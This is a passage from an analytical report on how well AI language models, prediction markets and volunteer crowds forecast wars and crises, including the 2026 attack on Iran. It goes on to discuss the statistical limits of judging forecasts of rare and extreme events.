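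The more capable models did better on yes/no questions. Whether a war will start is a question of this kind, so the results don't suggest that better models will be worse at predicting it. The results are more relevant to forecasts of how a war develops once it has begun. Deaths and refugee numbers can double several times in the first weeks and then level off after a ceasefire, and a model that extrapolates the early growth would exaggerate the worst case. Even here, the comparison with epidemics is loose, because an epidemic slows down once few people are left to infect, while a war between nuclear powers could keep escalating until there was little left to destroy. The heavy-tailed war sizes that Clauset analysed are totals for finished wars, so they don't show whether deaths typically grow in the explosive way that caused problems in these tests.

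The models also worked without search, and the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum in the epidemic and historical tests. A machine forecaster with search would probably look up how similar episodes ended. More reasoning alone may not be enough, since the correlation in the strategy games was even worse (−0.56) among models that reasoned at their default settings.

This suggests that governments should ask for a range as well as a yes/no probability when the size of an event matters. A forecaster who is excellent at judging whether a war will kill more than 1,000 people may still be very bad at judging whether it could kill a million. Conflict researchers have started to ask for ranges. In 2023/24, ViEWS, one of the best-known conflict forecasting systems, held a challenge to predict the number of deaths in armed conflicts, along with the uncertainty.

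### What weather forecasting can and cannot tell us

Weather forecasters have tested whether AI can predict events beyond past records. A study by Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated record-breaking heat compared with physics-based models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It argues that the earlier study compared AI models that predict an average, which tends to miss extremes, with a physics model that predicts one possible course of the weather. When the researchers compared full sets of possible outcomes for 2022, 39–45% of record temperatures were hotter than anything in the main European physics-based forecast, compared with 9–17% for the best AI model. The AI models' probabilities for records were also close to the observed frequencies.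 The evidence covers only one year and one variable, and the ranking became mixed when the researchers used a different dataset to decide which temperatures were records. The results also don't rule out that AI models have trouble going beyond their training data, which other researchers study by removing extreme events from that data and retraining the models. Still, they show that an event can be predictable even if it is unprecedented in one place. Record temperatures follow the same physics as ordinary ones, and the main dataset contained nearly 800,000 record readings in 2022 to check forecasts against, whereas wars between major powers have neither constant laws nor many cases to test forecasts on.

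### Is there a limit to what anyone can predict?

Some researchers think there is a limit to how accurately anyone can forecast geopolitics, however much data or computing power they have. One reason is that small events can have enormous effects. A Tunisian street vendor helped start uprisings across the Arab world when he set himself on fire in December 2010, and no model could have predicted that he would do it that day. Many events also depend on decisions that leaders have not yet made, so there is no fact yet for a forecaster to discover.

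Conflict models seem to support this view, because adding information often fails to improve them. Mueller and Rauh found that the prices of 60 commodities, which economists have linked to the causes of civil war, did not reliably improve forecasts based on conflict history and news. *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* (Mittermaier and Gottwick, 2026) tested two common explanations for violence between communities in West Africa: environmental pressures such as drought, and weak or distrusted government. Its models used data from 2012 to 2019 to forecast where violence would occur in 2020, on a grid of squares about 55 kilometres wide. Both sets of variables improved a model that used only population and wealth, but neither made any real difference once the model also included past violence.

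Mittermaier and Gottwick suggest that past violence already reflects the effects of drought and bad government. They also cite Chadefaux and Schincariol's work on self-reinforcing conflict, in which past violence becomes the best predictor of further violence, whatever started it. If so, other data may add little once fighting is under way.

That is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks, because it shows only that one kind of model has stopped improving with one kind of data, mostly in places that were already violent. Mittermaier and Gottwick attribute the uncertainty in conflict forecasts to missing data and a changing world as well as to chance, and better data could reduce at least the first. In the hard cases, newspapers contained useful signals that conflict history lacked, so researchers who had tested only conflict history would have put the ceiling far too low.

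How accurate a forecast can be depends partly on what the forecaster knows and how far ahead the event is. In 2005, an analyst could have known which governments were vulnerable to an uprising, but nobody could have known which protest would set off the Arab uprisings. If a leader has secretly ordered an attack for next Tuesday, the generals can predict it with high confidence, while a system that reads only public news can hardly predict it at all. An intelligence agency with secret information may therefore be able to forecast much more accurately than the best machine forecaster, even if it would do no better with the same information.

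More importantly, a ceiling on predictability limits discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate the countries that will have coups from those that won't, but it doesn't prevent calibration. Suppose forecasters can at best identify a group of countries in which one in five will have a coup this year. A forecaster who gives each of them a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, and the forecast is still useful. If chance were the only obstacle, a government could treat a 2% forecast as a 2% risk and accept that nobody could be more definite. Changes in the causes of coups are a more serious problem because they can make the 2% estimate wrong.

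The opposing view is that a forecaster who understands causes doesn't need precedents. For example, a forecaster can work out that a country able to strike back is a more dangerous target than one that can't, even without a record of past nuclear wars. Language models are trained on a large amount of writing about history and strategy, and could in principle use it to work out what a new weapon or alliance would change. The Covid-19 forecasts improved when the models had information about what they were forecasting, which suggests that models can sometimes use such background knowledge.

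The conflict data give this view only modest support. For countries that had been peaceful for ten years, Mueller and Rauh combined conflict history with standard causal variables, including child mortality, political institutions and discrimination against minorities. This gave a discrimination score of 0.66 for any outbreak of violence in the next quarter, compared with 0.81 when they combined conflict history with newspaper topics. The causal variables contained some information where history had almost none, but less than the news did. One reason is that most of them change slowly, so they can help identify fragile countries but seldom the timing of a breakdown. The hyperinflation forecasts point to another difficulty, that a model can state the right cause and still give a number that doesn't reflect it.

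Reasoning from causes seems most useful for deciding how far to trust a precedent. Suppose past cases suggest a 1% risk of a strike this month, but a new leader has just abandoned the treaty that kept the peace. A forecaster might see a one in ten chance that the old pattern no longer holds, and think the risk of a strike would be 10% if so. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%, nearly double the base rate. Ord and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to flawed arguments. The one in ten chance and the 10% risk are again matters of judgement. If the forecaster thought the risk under the new pattern was 30% instead, the combined estimate would be 3.9%.

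## Forecasts made before and during recent international crises

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after a publicly visible build-up. American forces had already struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By late February 2026, two American aircraft carriers were in the region, and three rounds of nuclear talks in Geneva had produced no deal. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran fired missiles at American bases in the Gulf. Language models, volunteer forecasters and bettors all recorded dated probabilities for this war, so their forecasts can be compared.

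### Five language models during the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, questioned five general-purpose language models whose training had ended before the war. They chose 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, partly by asking five people in the Middle East which moments they remembered most vividly. At each point, the models received articles that 12 news outlets had published before then. The number of articles grew from 158 at the first point to 1,787 at the last, when only the most recent ones fitted into the prompt.

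Each model answered 42 checkable questions once, ending each answer with a probability. The models phrased these probabilities differently, so two researchers extracted them from every answer by hand. The researchers gave every event at least a week to happen before counting it as a "no". Li and colleagues publish scores instead of probabilities, so some probabilities in the table are calculated from those scores.

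| Question and date | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Happened by mid-March? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strikes Iran (27 February) | 85% | 80% | 75% | 90% | 75% | yes |
| US puts sanctions or diplomacy before force (27 February) | 41% | 60% | 60% | 36% | 65% | no |
| Iran retaliates (28 February) | 88% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 85% | yes |
| Britain joins the war directly (1 March) | 20% | 15% | 55% | 18% | 65% | no |
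| NATO becomes involved (1 March) | 50% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 12% | no |
| Iran withdraws from non-proliferation commitments (2 March) | 85% | 85% | 80% | 66% | 95% | no |
| Nuclear weapons are used (2 March) | 5% | 15% | 8% | 3% | 15% | no |

On 27 February, the day before the attack, all five models rated an American strike as likely. In Claude's analysis, President Trump could not withdraw a deployment on this scale without concessions from Iran. The models' assessments of the Geneva talks differed more. Omani mediators had reported significant progress, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini interpreted this as a sign that the build-up was meant to strengthen Trump's hand in the negotiations. With hindsight, Li and colleagues describe these models as susceptible to "diplomatic smokescreens", but at the time no outsider could tell whether the talks were a cover for the attack or a real attempt at a deal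 that was about to fail.

The answers to the two questions are also hard to reconcile. Gemini gave a 75% probability to a strike and 65% to the United States putting sanctions or diplomacy first. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because neither question had a deadline and Washington could negotiate for some months and then attack. But when Li and colleagues asked on the same date how the crisis would probably end, all the models described a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. A minister would therefore have come away expecting either war or a deal, depending on whether they asked if there would be a strike or how the crisis would be resolved.

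The answers on nuclear weapons range from 3% to 15%. In their written reasoning, the models rated an Iranian threat to build a bomb as much more likely than anyone using one. Even so, 15% is very high compared with the median of 1% that nuclear experts gave in 2024 for a deliberate detonation anywhere by 2030, although the experts were not answering during a war. Nobody used a nuclear weapon, as all five models had forecast, so the outcome doesn't help much in choosing between 3% and 15%.

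Li and colleagues score each answer by how close it was to the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.80 if the event happened and 0.20 if it didn't. The models averaged 0.79 on economic effects, 0.74 on the outbreak of fighting, and 0.67 on both the war's spread to other countries and political signals. The researchers conclude that models are more reliable on questions that depend on material causes, such as the closure of a gas terminal, than on questions that depend on what leaders intend. The economic questions may also have been easier. One was whether gas prices would rise after Qatar halted production, which few people would have doubted.

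The scores are even weaker evidence of which model is best, because this scoring method rewards overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 75% to every event would average 0.625, but could raise that to 0.75 by answering 100% every time. GPT-5.4 scored lowest, at 0.63, while the others scored between 0.73 and 0.75. It may just have been more cautious. Li and colleagues warn that confident styles can inflate the scores.

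A more serious problem is that later news seems to have reached the models. Claude's answer about whether Iran would retaliate should have used only news from before the Iranian strikes of 28 February, but it said that Iran had already fired on American bases in five countries. It also named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as the new supreme leader, an appointment the study dates to 3 March. Most likely, news sites had updated some pages after publishing them, and the researchers' software collected the later text under the earlier date. Claude's 95% for retaliation was therefore not really a forecast. Claude's published remarks from 27 February show no sign of later news, but Li and colleagues assembled the news for that date in the same way.

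The models' probabilities could also have come from other people's estimates. Qwen's notes on retaliation refer to an 18 February article in which a source put the chance of American military action at 90%. The articles supplied on 27 February went back to the start of the month, so they probably included this figure, and the models' own probabilities that day were 75–90%.

Li and colleagues present their work as a case study and warn against treating it as a benchmark. The war was still going on when they finished, so some outcomes they labelled "no" might later have become "yes", and a longer or shorter window could have changed the labels. Extracting probabilities from the models' answers also takes judgement. Claude wrote that Iran was unlikely to formally withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet its score implies a forecast of 66%, perhaps because it gave separate figures for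 formal and informal withdrawal.

### What people and markets expected

Polymarket offered contracts on an American strike on Iran with 63 different deadlines in 2026. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reconstructs their prices from the public record of every trade. Prices for the last week before the strike come from *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (bne IntelliNews, 2026), which reported them on 23 February, and *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026), which gives the price 71 minutes before the news broke.

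Volunteers forecast the same event without betting money on Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the company Good Judgment. On 21 February, the crowd forecast for the site's question *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2026) was 75%, about 13 percentage points higher than a month earlier.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | US strike on Iran by | Probability |
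|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Polymarket | 31 January | 78% |
| 30 January | Polymarket | 28 February | about 60% |
| 21 February | Polymarket | 28 February | 20% |
| 21 February | Polymarket | 31 March | 63% |
| 21 February | Polymarket | 31 December | 75% |
| 21 February | Good Judgment Open | 26 December | 75% |
| 23 February | Polymarket | 27 February | 13% |
| 27 February | Polymarket | 28 February | 7% |
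| 27 February | Five language models | no deadline | 75–90% |
| 71 minutes before the news | Polymarket | 28 February | 17% |

On 27 February, the models gave a 75–90% chance of a strike, but the question they were asked didn't specify a deadline. The market's 7% was for a strike within about two days. If the models' forecasts were for a strike at some point in 2026, they roughly matched those of both crowds. If they were for a strike by mid-March, when the researchers settled the answers, they were much higher than the traders' forecasts, which were below 50% for every deadline up to that point. Without a specified deadline, nobody can say whether the models did better than the market.

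The market's fall from 60% to 7% just before the attack is about what would happen if traders' view of the daily risk never changed as the deadline approached. A 60% chance over the 30 days to the end of February is equal to about 3% a day. At that rate, the chance of war starting by the deadline would be about 22% with eight days left and 6% with two days left, close to the actual prices of 20% and 7%. Traders seem to have thought throughout February that war was about equally likely to start on any day, including the last few.

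Forecasters also drew different conclusions from the same events. Metaculus' *Will the United States attack Iran before April 2026?*, which drew 402 forecasters, lists a report that the Geneva talks had ended without a deal as a reason to expect an attack. GPT-5.4 treated reported progress in the talks as a reason to expect more diplomacy. Metaculus also lists the military build-up and the weakness of the Iranian government as arguments for an attack, and regional powers' opposition to the use of their airspace as an argument against one.

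### Whether an event will happen and when

Fan and colleagues found the same pattern across Polymarket's other contracts on conflicts. They treat the prices for all the deadlines on one question as a single forecast of the event's date, which they split into two parts. The first, π, is the probability that the event happens by the last deadline. The second, G, is the probability that it happens by some earlier date, given that it happens by the last deadline. The price for the earlier date is π × G. On 21 February, the price for a strike by the end of the month was 20%, which combined a 75% chance of a strike by the last deadline with a 27% chance that such a strike would come by the end of the month.

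Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the log score divides in the same way. In bits (base-2 logarithms), a 20% forecast of something that happens scores −2.32. Most of this penalty, −1.91, comes from giving only a 27% chance that the strike would come so soon, and the other −0.42 comes from giving the strike itself 75% instead of 100%.

Across 282 such sets of contracts, prices provided 0.25 bits of information a day about whether an event would happen, compared with a forecast based on how often such events happen. They provided only 0.04 bits about when it would happen, compared with spreading the same total probability evenly over the remaining days, and even that could be due to chance. While traders gave an event less than a 20% chance, the dates implied by their prices were worse than the even spread, so a low price on a war is almost no help in predicting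 which week it might start.

These prices are still useful as warnings if the reader combines the prices of contracts with different deadlines. Fan and colleagues looked at whether an event followed within seven days, which was true on 3.9% of the days they examined. If an analyst sets the alarm threshold low enough to catch half of these events, about 27% of the alarms are right. That is roughly seven times the base rate, but it still means almost three false alarms for every correct one. Using the price of a single contract lowers the share of correct alarms to 21%, because a contract that expires next month also covers strikes that come after the seven-day window.

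### Visible build-ups, surprises and false alarms

Events that governments prepare in public are much easier to forecast. Fan and colleagues collected 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened and dated each by its first report. Among the events with a prediction-market contract, the most heavily traded contract stood at 50% or more one day before that report in 56% of cases. For 51 central bank interest-rate decisions, whose dates are known in advance, the figure was 100%.

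| Kind of event | Number of events | Median price one day before |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, meetings and calls | 61 | 97% |
| Sanctions and diplomatic measures | 18 | 76% |
| Military strikes | 49 | 32% |
| Ceasefires | 22 | 32% |

Diplomats usually announce a meeting, while generals try to hide a strike. After Fan and colleagues adjusted for deadlines and trading volume, markets still priced talks 37 percentage points above strikes, so differences in deadlines explain only part of the gap. More trading also did not seem to bring earlier warnings, which is evidence against the idea that a bigger market would solve the problem.

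The capture of Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 was only partly a surprise. Polymarket had offered contracts on American forces entering Venezuela since the previous year, but traders thought it unlikely to happen in January. A criminal case provides the best evidence of how unlikely. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that a soldier who helped plan the raid bet about $33,000 on it and made about $410,000. La Nación's *Qué se sabe del soldado que participó en la captura de Maduro* dates the bets to between 27 December and 2 January. If he held his winning contracts until they paid out, he bought them for an average of at most 7.5% of their payout, which implies that traders gave the raid a chance of about one in thirteen or less in the week before it.

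Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 followed months of visible troop movements and public American warnings, while Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 took the Israeli government by surprise. Today's AI forecasters can't be fairly tested on either event because they learned what happened from their training data. Li and colleagues cite research showing that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. Only crises that begin after a model's training ends can test it fairly, so AI forecasters have a short track record.

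Few forecasts exist for complete surprises, because people write questions about dangers they have already noticed. Of the 208 events that Fan and colleagues collected, 76 had a main contract that opened less than a week beforehand, so it had no price from a week or more before the event to judge. The list also excludes events that nobody thought to bet on.

Traders have also given high probabilities to events that did not happen by the deadline. On 14 January, they gave a 78% chance to an American strike on Iran by the end of that month. No strike came until about six weeks after that forecast, so evacuating citizens that week would have been premature, and concluding in February that the danger had been exaggerated would have been wrong. Such early alarms are fairly common. Of the 180 contracts that expired unfulfilled in the 90 days before one of the 208 events, 35 had closed at 50% or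 more on at least one day.

Those alarms were wrong only about the date, since the events happened later. The models' forecasts that Iran would abandon its non-proliferation commitments were a different kind of false alarm. All five models put the probability at 66% or higher. Gemini's forecast was 95%, with the explanation that a government fighting for survival would see the treaty as a liability. Iran had not withdrawn by mid-March. The forecasts seem to rest on the assumption that because the war was extreme, every extreme step had become likely, but a state under attack can still have good reasons to keep a treaty that places little burden on it.

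### Inside knowledge in prediction markets

Researchers often compare machine forecasters with market prices, which is unfair if some traders already know the outcome. Mitts and Ofir describe reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million from bets placed in the hours before the attack on Iran. The accounts bet on a strike by 28 February, at prices as low as 10%. Israeli authorities have charged a civilian and a reservist with using classified information to bet on Polymarket. The U.S. soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid pleaded not guilty in April (CBS News, *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to charges of gambling on Maduro raid*, 2026). In August, prosecutors were asking the judge to reject his motion to dismiss the case (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026).

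GZERO Media reports that the day before the attack, more than 150 accounts correctly bet that it would come on 28 February. This doesn't prove that they had inside knowledge. Traders had by then put more than $372 million into contracts on a strike, with a new deadline almost every day, so some of them were bound to pick the right one.

Mitts and Ofir tried to measure the problem across more than 93,000 Polymarket markets. They flagged about 211,000 account-market pairs as suspicious, based on the size of the bet, its timing, its profitability and whether the trader bet in only one direction. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits. The win rate is hard to interpret because profitability was one of the criteria for flagging a bet. They acknowledge that some of the patterns could be coincidence and that a suspicious bet might be one half of a hedge.

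Fan and colleagues looked for the same thing with a different method and found much less. They estimate that between 7% and 11% of the accounts that traded on at least ten conflict questions have real skill at timing. But adding these accounts' purchases from the past day to the current price did not improve predictions of whether an event was close. The two results are compatible, because Fan and colleagues took prices once a day, at midnight UTC, and could easily have missed a bet placed an hour before an attack. Many of the skilled accounts may also have made their money by selling overpriced contracts to impatient bettors, which requires no secret information.

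Inside knowledge seems to affect prices mainly in the last hours. The share of the 208 events priced at 50% or more rose from 56% a day before the first report to 64% six hours before and 78% one minute before. Some of that rise may come from earlier reports that the researchers missed. A fair comparison between an AI system and a market should use prices from at least a day before the event, when most traders probably knew only what the AI system could have known. The same caution applies to AI systems that read market prices before answering, because a system that raises its forecast in the final hours may be getting credit for leaked information.

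Suspicious bets also attract imitators. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, analysed 66,425 long-shot bets for *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). According to CTech, it found that one suspected insider's bet before the June 2025 strikes on Iran was followed by a $200,000 bet from an automated trader and a $100,000 bet from a large trader. Imitation makes the price more accurate if the first trader knows something, but makes one person's guess look like a consensus if the trader is only guessing. The head of the blockchain-analysis firm Bubblemaps, quoted by ForkLog, warns that a government could exploit this by placing bets to mislead an adversary. A state about to start a war could easily afford to bet a few hundred thousand dollars, though no confirmed case seems to be known.

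### How much a few crises can show

The attack on Iran provides little evidence about which of the five models forecasts best. Claude gave the strike a 90% probability and GPT-5.4 gave it 75%. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely to be the better forecaster of this war should, after the attack, give Claude only about a 55% chance of being the better one. Judging forecasters only on wars that broke out also tends to favour those that always predict war.

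The 42 questions are not independent tests. If Iran had asked for a ceasefire on the first day, the outcomes of most later questions would have changed. Fan and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale, since their 338 sets of contracts come from only 45 separate conflicts or disputes. This is one reason their estimate of how much information prices carry about timing is so uncertain.

A single crisis can still show that a forecaster is very bad. If the models had put the chance of a strike at 1% on 27 February, with two carriers in place and the talks stalling, the attack would have been strong evidence that they could not detect preparations for war. They avoided that error, assuming they had no access to later news, but it was fairly easy to avoid because both crowds had put the chance of a strike by the end of the year at 75% a week earlier. Neither this war nor the Maduro raid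 shows whether AI models can forecast a danger that people have overlooked.

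## Why one outcome cannot confirm or refute a small probability

Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of a coup in some country this year, another gives 3%, and one of them is right. We start out thinking each is equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a coup, the probability that the first is right rises only to 50.5%, because the first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 97%. A coup would shift the odds much more, to three to one in favour of the second forecaster, but would still leave a 25% chance that the first was right.

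A coup would be stronger evidence against a much lower forecast. If the first forecaster had said 0.01%, the odds against that forecast would be 300 to one. So a single event can come close to refuting an extremely small probability, even though a year without a coup can't confirm it.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events whose true probability is 3%. On average three of them would happen, but there is a 5% chance (0.97^100) that none do. If the true probability were 1%, the chance that none happen would be 37%. Seeing none happen therefore favours 1% over 3% by about eight to one. If two of the 100 events happened, the result would barely favour either probability.

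A more dependable test would wrongly reject a correct 1% forecast no more than 5% of the time, and would detect a true rate of 3% at least 80% of the time. With p₀ as the stated probability and p₁ as the true one, the usual approximation for the number of cases is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

This approximation gives about 240 cases, but it relies on the bell curve, which fits poorly when so few events occur. An exact binomial calculation shows that a test with 240 cases would detect the error only 73% of the time, and that about 260 cases are needed for 80%. The test would then reject the 1% forecast if six or more of the events happened.

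| Stated probability | True probability | Independent cases needed (approximation) | Events to expect at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| 1% | 5% | 75 | 4 |
| 1% | 3% | 240 | 7 |
| 1% | 2% | 790 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,400 | 7 |

Three of these rows describe the same threefold error. Each time the probabilities fall by a factor of ten, the number of cases needed rises about tenfold, but the number of events among them stays at six or seven. Showing that a forecaster understates a risk by a factor of three therefore requires waiting for about seven such events.

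Collecting 240 cases is feasible for coups, because a forecaster who covers 50 countries gets 250 country-years in five years. For nuclear use between the six pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, it would take 40 years, and each of the seven events would be a nuclear attack.

### What the Brier score and the log score each give up

A forecaster who gives a coup a 1% chance when the true probability is 3% worsens the average Brier score by (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004, and the average log score by 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99), or about 0.013. Because the two scores have different scales, these figures are easier to interpret beside a more ordinary error. Giving a candidate in a close election a 40% chance when the true probability is 50% worsens the Brier score by 0.01 and the log score by about 0.020. The election error is therefore 25 times as large as the coup error in Brier score,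 but only about one and a half times as large in log score. When a test mixes rare events with ordinary ones, the log score is the better choice for anyone who cares about the rare ones.

Using the log score instead of the Brier score doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. If one forecaster always says 1% and another always says 3%, both scores depend only on how many of the events happen. Over 100 questions, the 1% forecaster does better on both scores if fewer than two events happen, and the 3% forecaster does better if more than two happen. With exactly two, the Brier scores tie and the 3% forecaster does slightly better on the log score. If the true probability is 3%, the 1% forecaster still does better on both scores in 19% of such tests.

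Some statisticians have tried to get more information from the same data with weighted scores, which put extra emphasis on extreme outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) tested this on simulated data from a bell curve, comparing the correct forecast with one that gave too much probability to extreme values. When the weighted scores concentrated on the far tail, tests based on them detected the error much less often than tests based on the plain log score. The theoretical reason is that when one of two forecasts is correct, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened, and the difference between their log scores is the logarithm of that ratio.

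The log score can penalize a single mistake heavily. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01%, the penalty is 9.2, as much as a forecaster would lose on average by saying 1% instead of a correct 3% on 700 questions. One misread resolution rule can therefore decide a ranking, whereas the Brier penalty for a single yes/no question can't exceed 1. To show how much depends on one case, a tournament could publish the log score with and without each forecaster's worst miss, along with the number of rare events that happened.

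### Crises are not independent cases

All these sample sizes assume that the events are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 questions concern five crises, with 20 questions about each, and that the 20 events in a crisis either all happen or all fail to happen. If the true probability is 3%, the chance that none of the 100 events happens rises from 5% to 86% (0.97^5), because there are only five independent cases. Dependence can also make correct forecasts look far too low. If the true probability is 1% and the events in one crisis happen, 20 of the 100 events happen, which is twenty times as many as the forecasts implied.

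Real questions about the same crisis are less closely related than that. Survey statisticians estimate that n questions in groups of m carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent questions, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If the correlation is 0.2, 240 questions, with 20 on each of 12 crises, are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, far fewer than the test needs. Analysts usually have to guess the correlation because they have too few rare events to estimate it.

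Forecasts also overlap in time. A system that estimates the chance of a coup within the next year, and updates its estimate every month, produces 240 forecasts in 20 years. One coup determines the outcome of 12 of them. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to check whether one forecaster is better than another, can correct for this overlap. As Lerch and colleagues explain, the errors of an ideal forecaster looking k steps ahead should be correlated only if the forecasts are less than k steps apart, so the test adds the covariances between those errors to its estimate of the uncertainty. For the monthly coup forecasts, it would include covariances between forecasts up to 11 months apart.

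The correction can't account for causes that many crises share. If a major power stops protecting friendly governments, the risk of a coup rises in a dozen countries at once and may stay high for years. A forecaster who misses the policy change will underestimate the risk in all of them, so the forecasts for those countries aren't independent cases. The problem is especially severe for nuclear crises, because most of them involve the same few governments.

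### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Most people never see a forecaster's full record. They hear about forecasts after a war, a crash or an earthquake, when journalists ask who saw it coming. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in a trial over the lack of warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Three years later, Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists but upheld a two-year sentence for the official.

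If people check forecasts only when a catastrophe has happened, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes, a third of whose variation was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it perfectly. Another knew only the long-run average. A third, the "extremist," knew as much as the first but added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes to every forecast.

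| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, outcomes in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average only | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does by far the worst over all the outcomes but the best on the most extreme ones. Those outcomes were mostly due to bad luck that nobody could have predicted, so only someone who always exaggerates would have come near them. The ranking reversed in the same way when the three gave full probability distributions and the researchers used the log score. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, but this offers little reassurance in geopolitics, because much of what determines whether a crisis ends in war can't be seen beforehand.

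*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes an incentive to exaggerate the risk of a disaster. A forecaster who does so gains a reputation if the disaster occurs and loses nothing if it doesn't, since nobody checks. Giving disasters extra weight in a score has a similar effect. If a ministry multiplies the penalty by fifty whenever a war breaks out, a forecaster who believes the risk is 2% gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%. The ministry may be right that missing a war is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, but it should account for that in its decisions, not in how it scores forecasts.

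An inquiry into a surprise war should group cases by the probability the forecaster gave, not by the outcome. It should collect every occasion on which the forecaster put the risk of war at about 2%, including those forgotten because no war followed, and count how many ended in war. If about one in fifty did, the forecaster's 2% estimates were well calibrated.

### How large the disaster might be

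Forecasts that give a probability for every possible death toll in a war can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about the largest wars, which are too few to affect the average. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a separate property, tail calibration, which has two parts, occurrence and severity. If the threshold is 100,000 deaths, occurrence requires that wars pass it as often as the forecasts imply. Severity requires that the death tolls of the wars that pass it match the forecasts for such wars. For example, if the forecaster gives each war that passes the threshold a one in ten chance of exceeding some higher death toll, only one in ten of those wars should exceed it.

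A forecaster can get either part right without the other. One who gives every large war three times its true probability may still describe correctly how deadly large wars are. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster with the opposite fault. Applied to wars, this forecaster knows what proportion of conflicts are much more prone to grow than others, but not which ones. The average forecast of passing the threshold is right. But the wars that pass it are mostly the ones prone to grow, and they turn out far larger than predicted because the forecaster treated many of them as ordinary.

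Checking tail calibration takes a separate analysis, because the usual scores can't be relied on to reveal it. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that this is true of every proper score. Whatever the truth is, if a heavier-tailed forecast is possible, mixing a small enough amount of it into the correct forecast gives a forecast with the wrong kind of tail whose expected score is as close as you like to the best possible one.

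Suppose, for example, that the true chance of a war killing more than x million people is e^(−x), which makes the chance of more than 20 million deaths about two in a billion. A forecaster gives this curve 99.9% of the weight and a heavy-tailed curve, (1 + x)^(−1.5), the other 0.1%. The forecast chance of more than 20 million deaths is then about one in 100,000, which is 5,000 times too high, yet the average log score gets worse by no more than about 0.001 per war. The reverse mistake is just as hard to notice and more dangerous. If the true chance includes the heavy-tailed part and the forecaster leaves it out, the forecast is 5,000 times too low, and the average score again gets worse by less than 0.001.

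The theorem applies only to forecasts that cover a whole range of event sizes. On a single yes/no question, such as whether a war will kill more than 20 million people, the true probability still gets the best expected score, and the only obstacle to judging forecasts is the small number of cases. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often want something less extreme than the shape of the tail, such as the level that losses exceed one time in a hundred, and that scores are better at evaluating forecasts of this kind.

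Using several scores at once doesn't solve the problem, as Allen and colleagues show. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) propose scoring only the largest observations, each divided by a threshold that rises as more data comes in, in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*. In their tests, this method could distinguish different kinds of tail. They developed it with insurers in mind and applied it to injury claims from car accidents, which are plentiful. But Clauset's dataset of wars between states has 95 entries, so its largest tenth is nine or ten wars.

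### Warnings that prevent the event

Forecasts of political events can change what happens. A warning of a coup may lead a president to replace the head of the palace guard. If no coup follows, the warning looks like a false alarm, even though it may have prevented one. Lerch and colleagues, who use the term "forecaster's dilemma" for a different problem, mention that marketing researchers had already used it for this one, since a sales forecast can influence which products a company develops.

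Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of attack on 100 occasions, and each forecast is correct if the government doesn't act. If the government reacts each time in a way that cuts the risk to 5%, about five attacks will happen instead of 20, and the forecaster will appear to have overstated the risk fourfold. If the developer then recalibrates the system on this record, it will forecast 5% in the same circumstances. The government may stop reacting, and the risk will return to 20%. A warning can also raise the risk. If a public warning of war causes the other side to mobilise, the forecaster may get credit for predicting a war that the warning helped to start.

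The simplest way to recover some of the lost information is to ask for two probabilities in advance, one if the government acts and one if it doesn't, and to score only the one whose condition came true. In the example, a forecaster who had said "20% if you do nothing, 5% if you reinforce the border" would score well on the 5% forecast. The 20% forecast, which justified acting, would remain untested.

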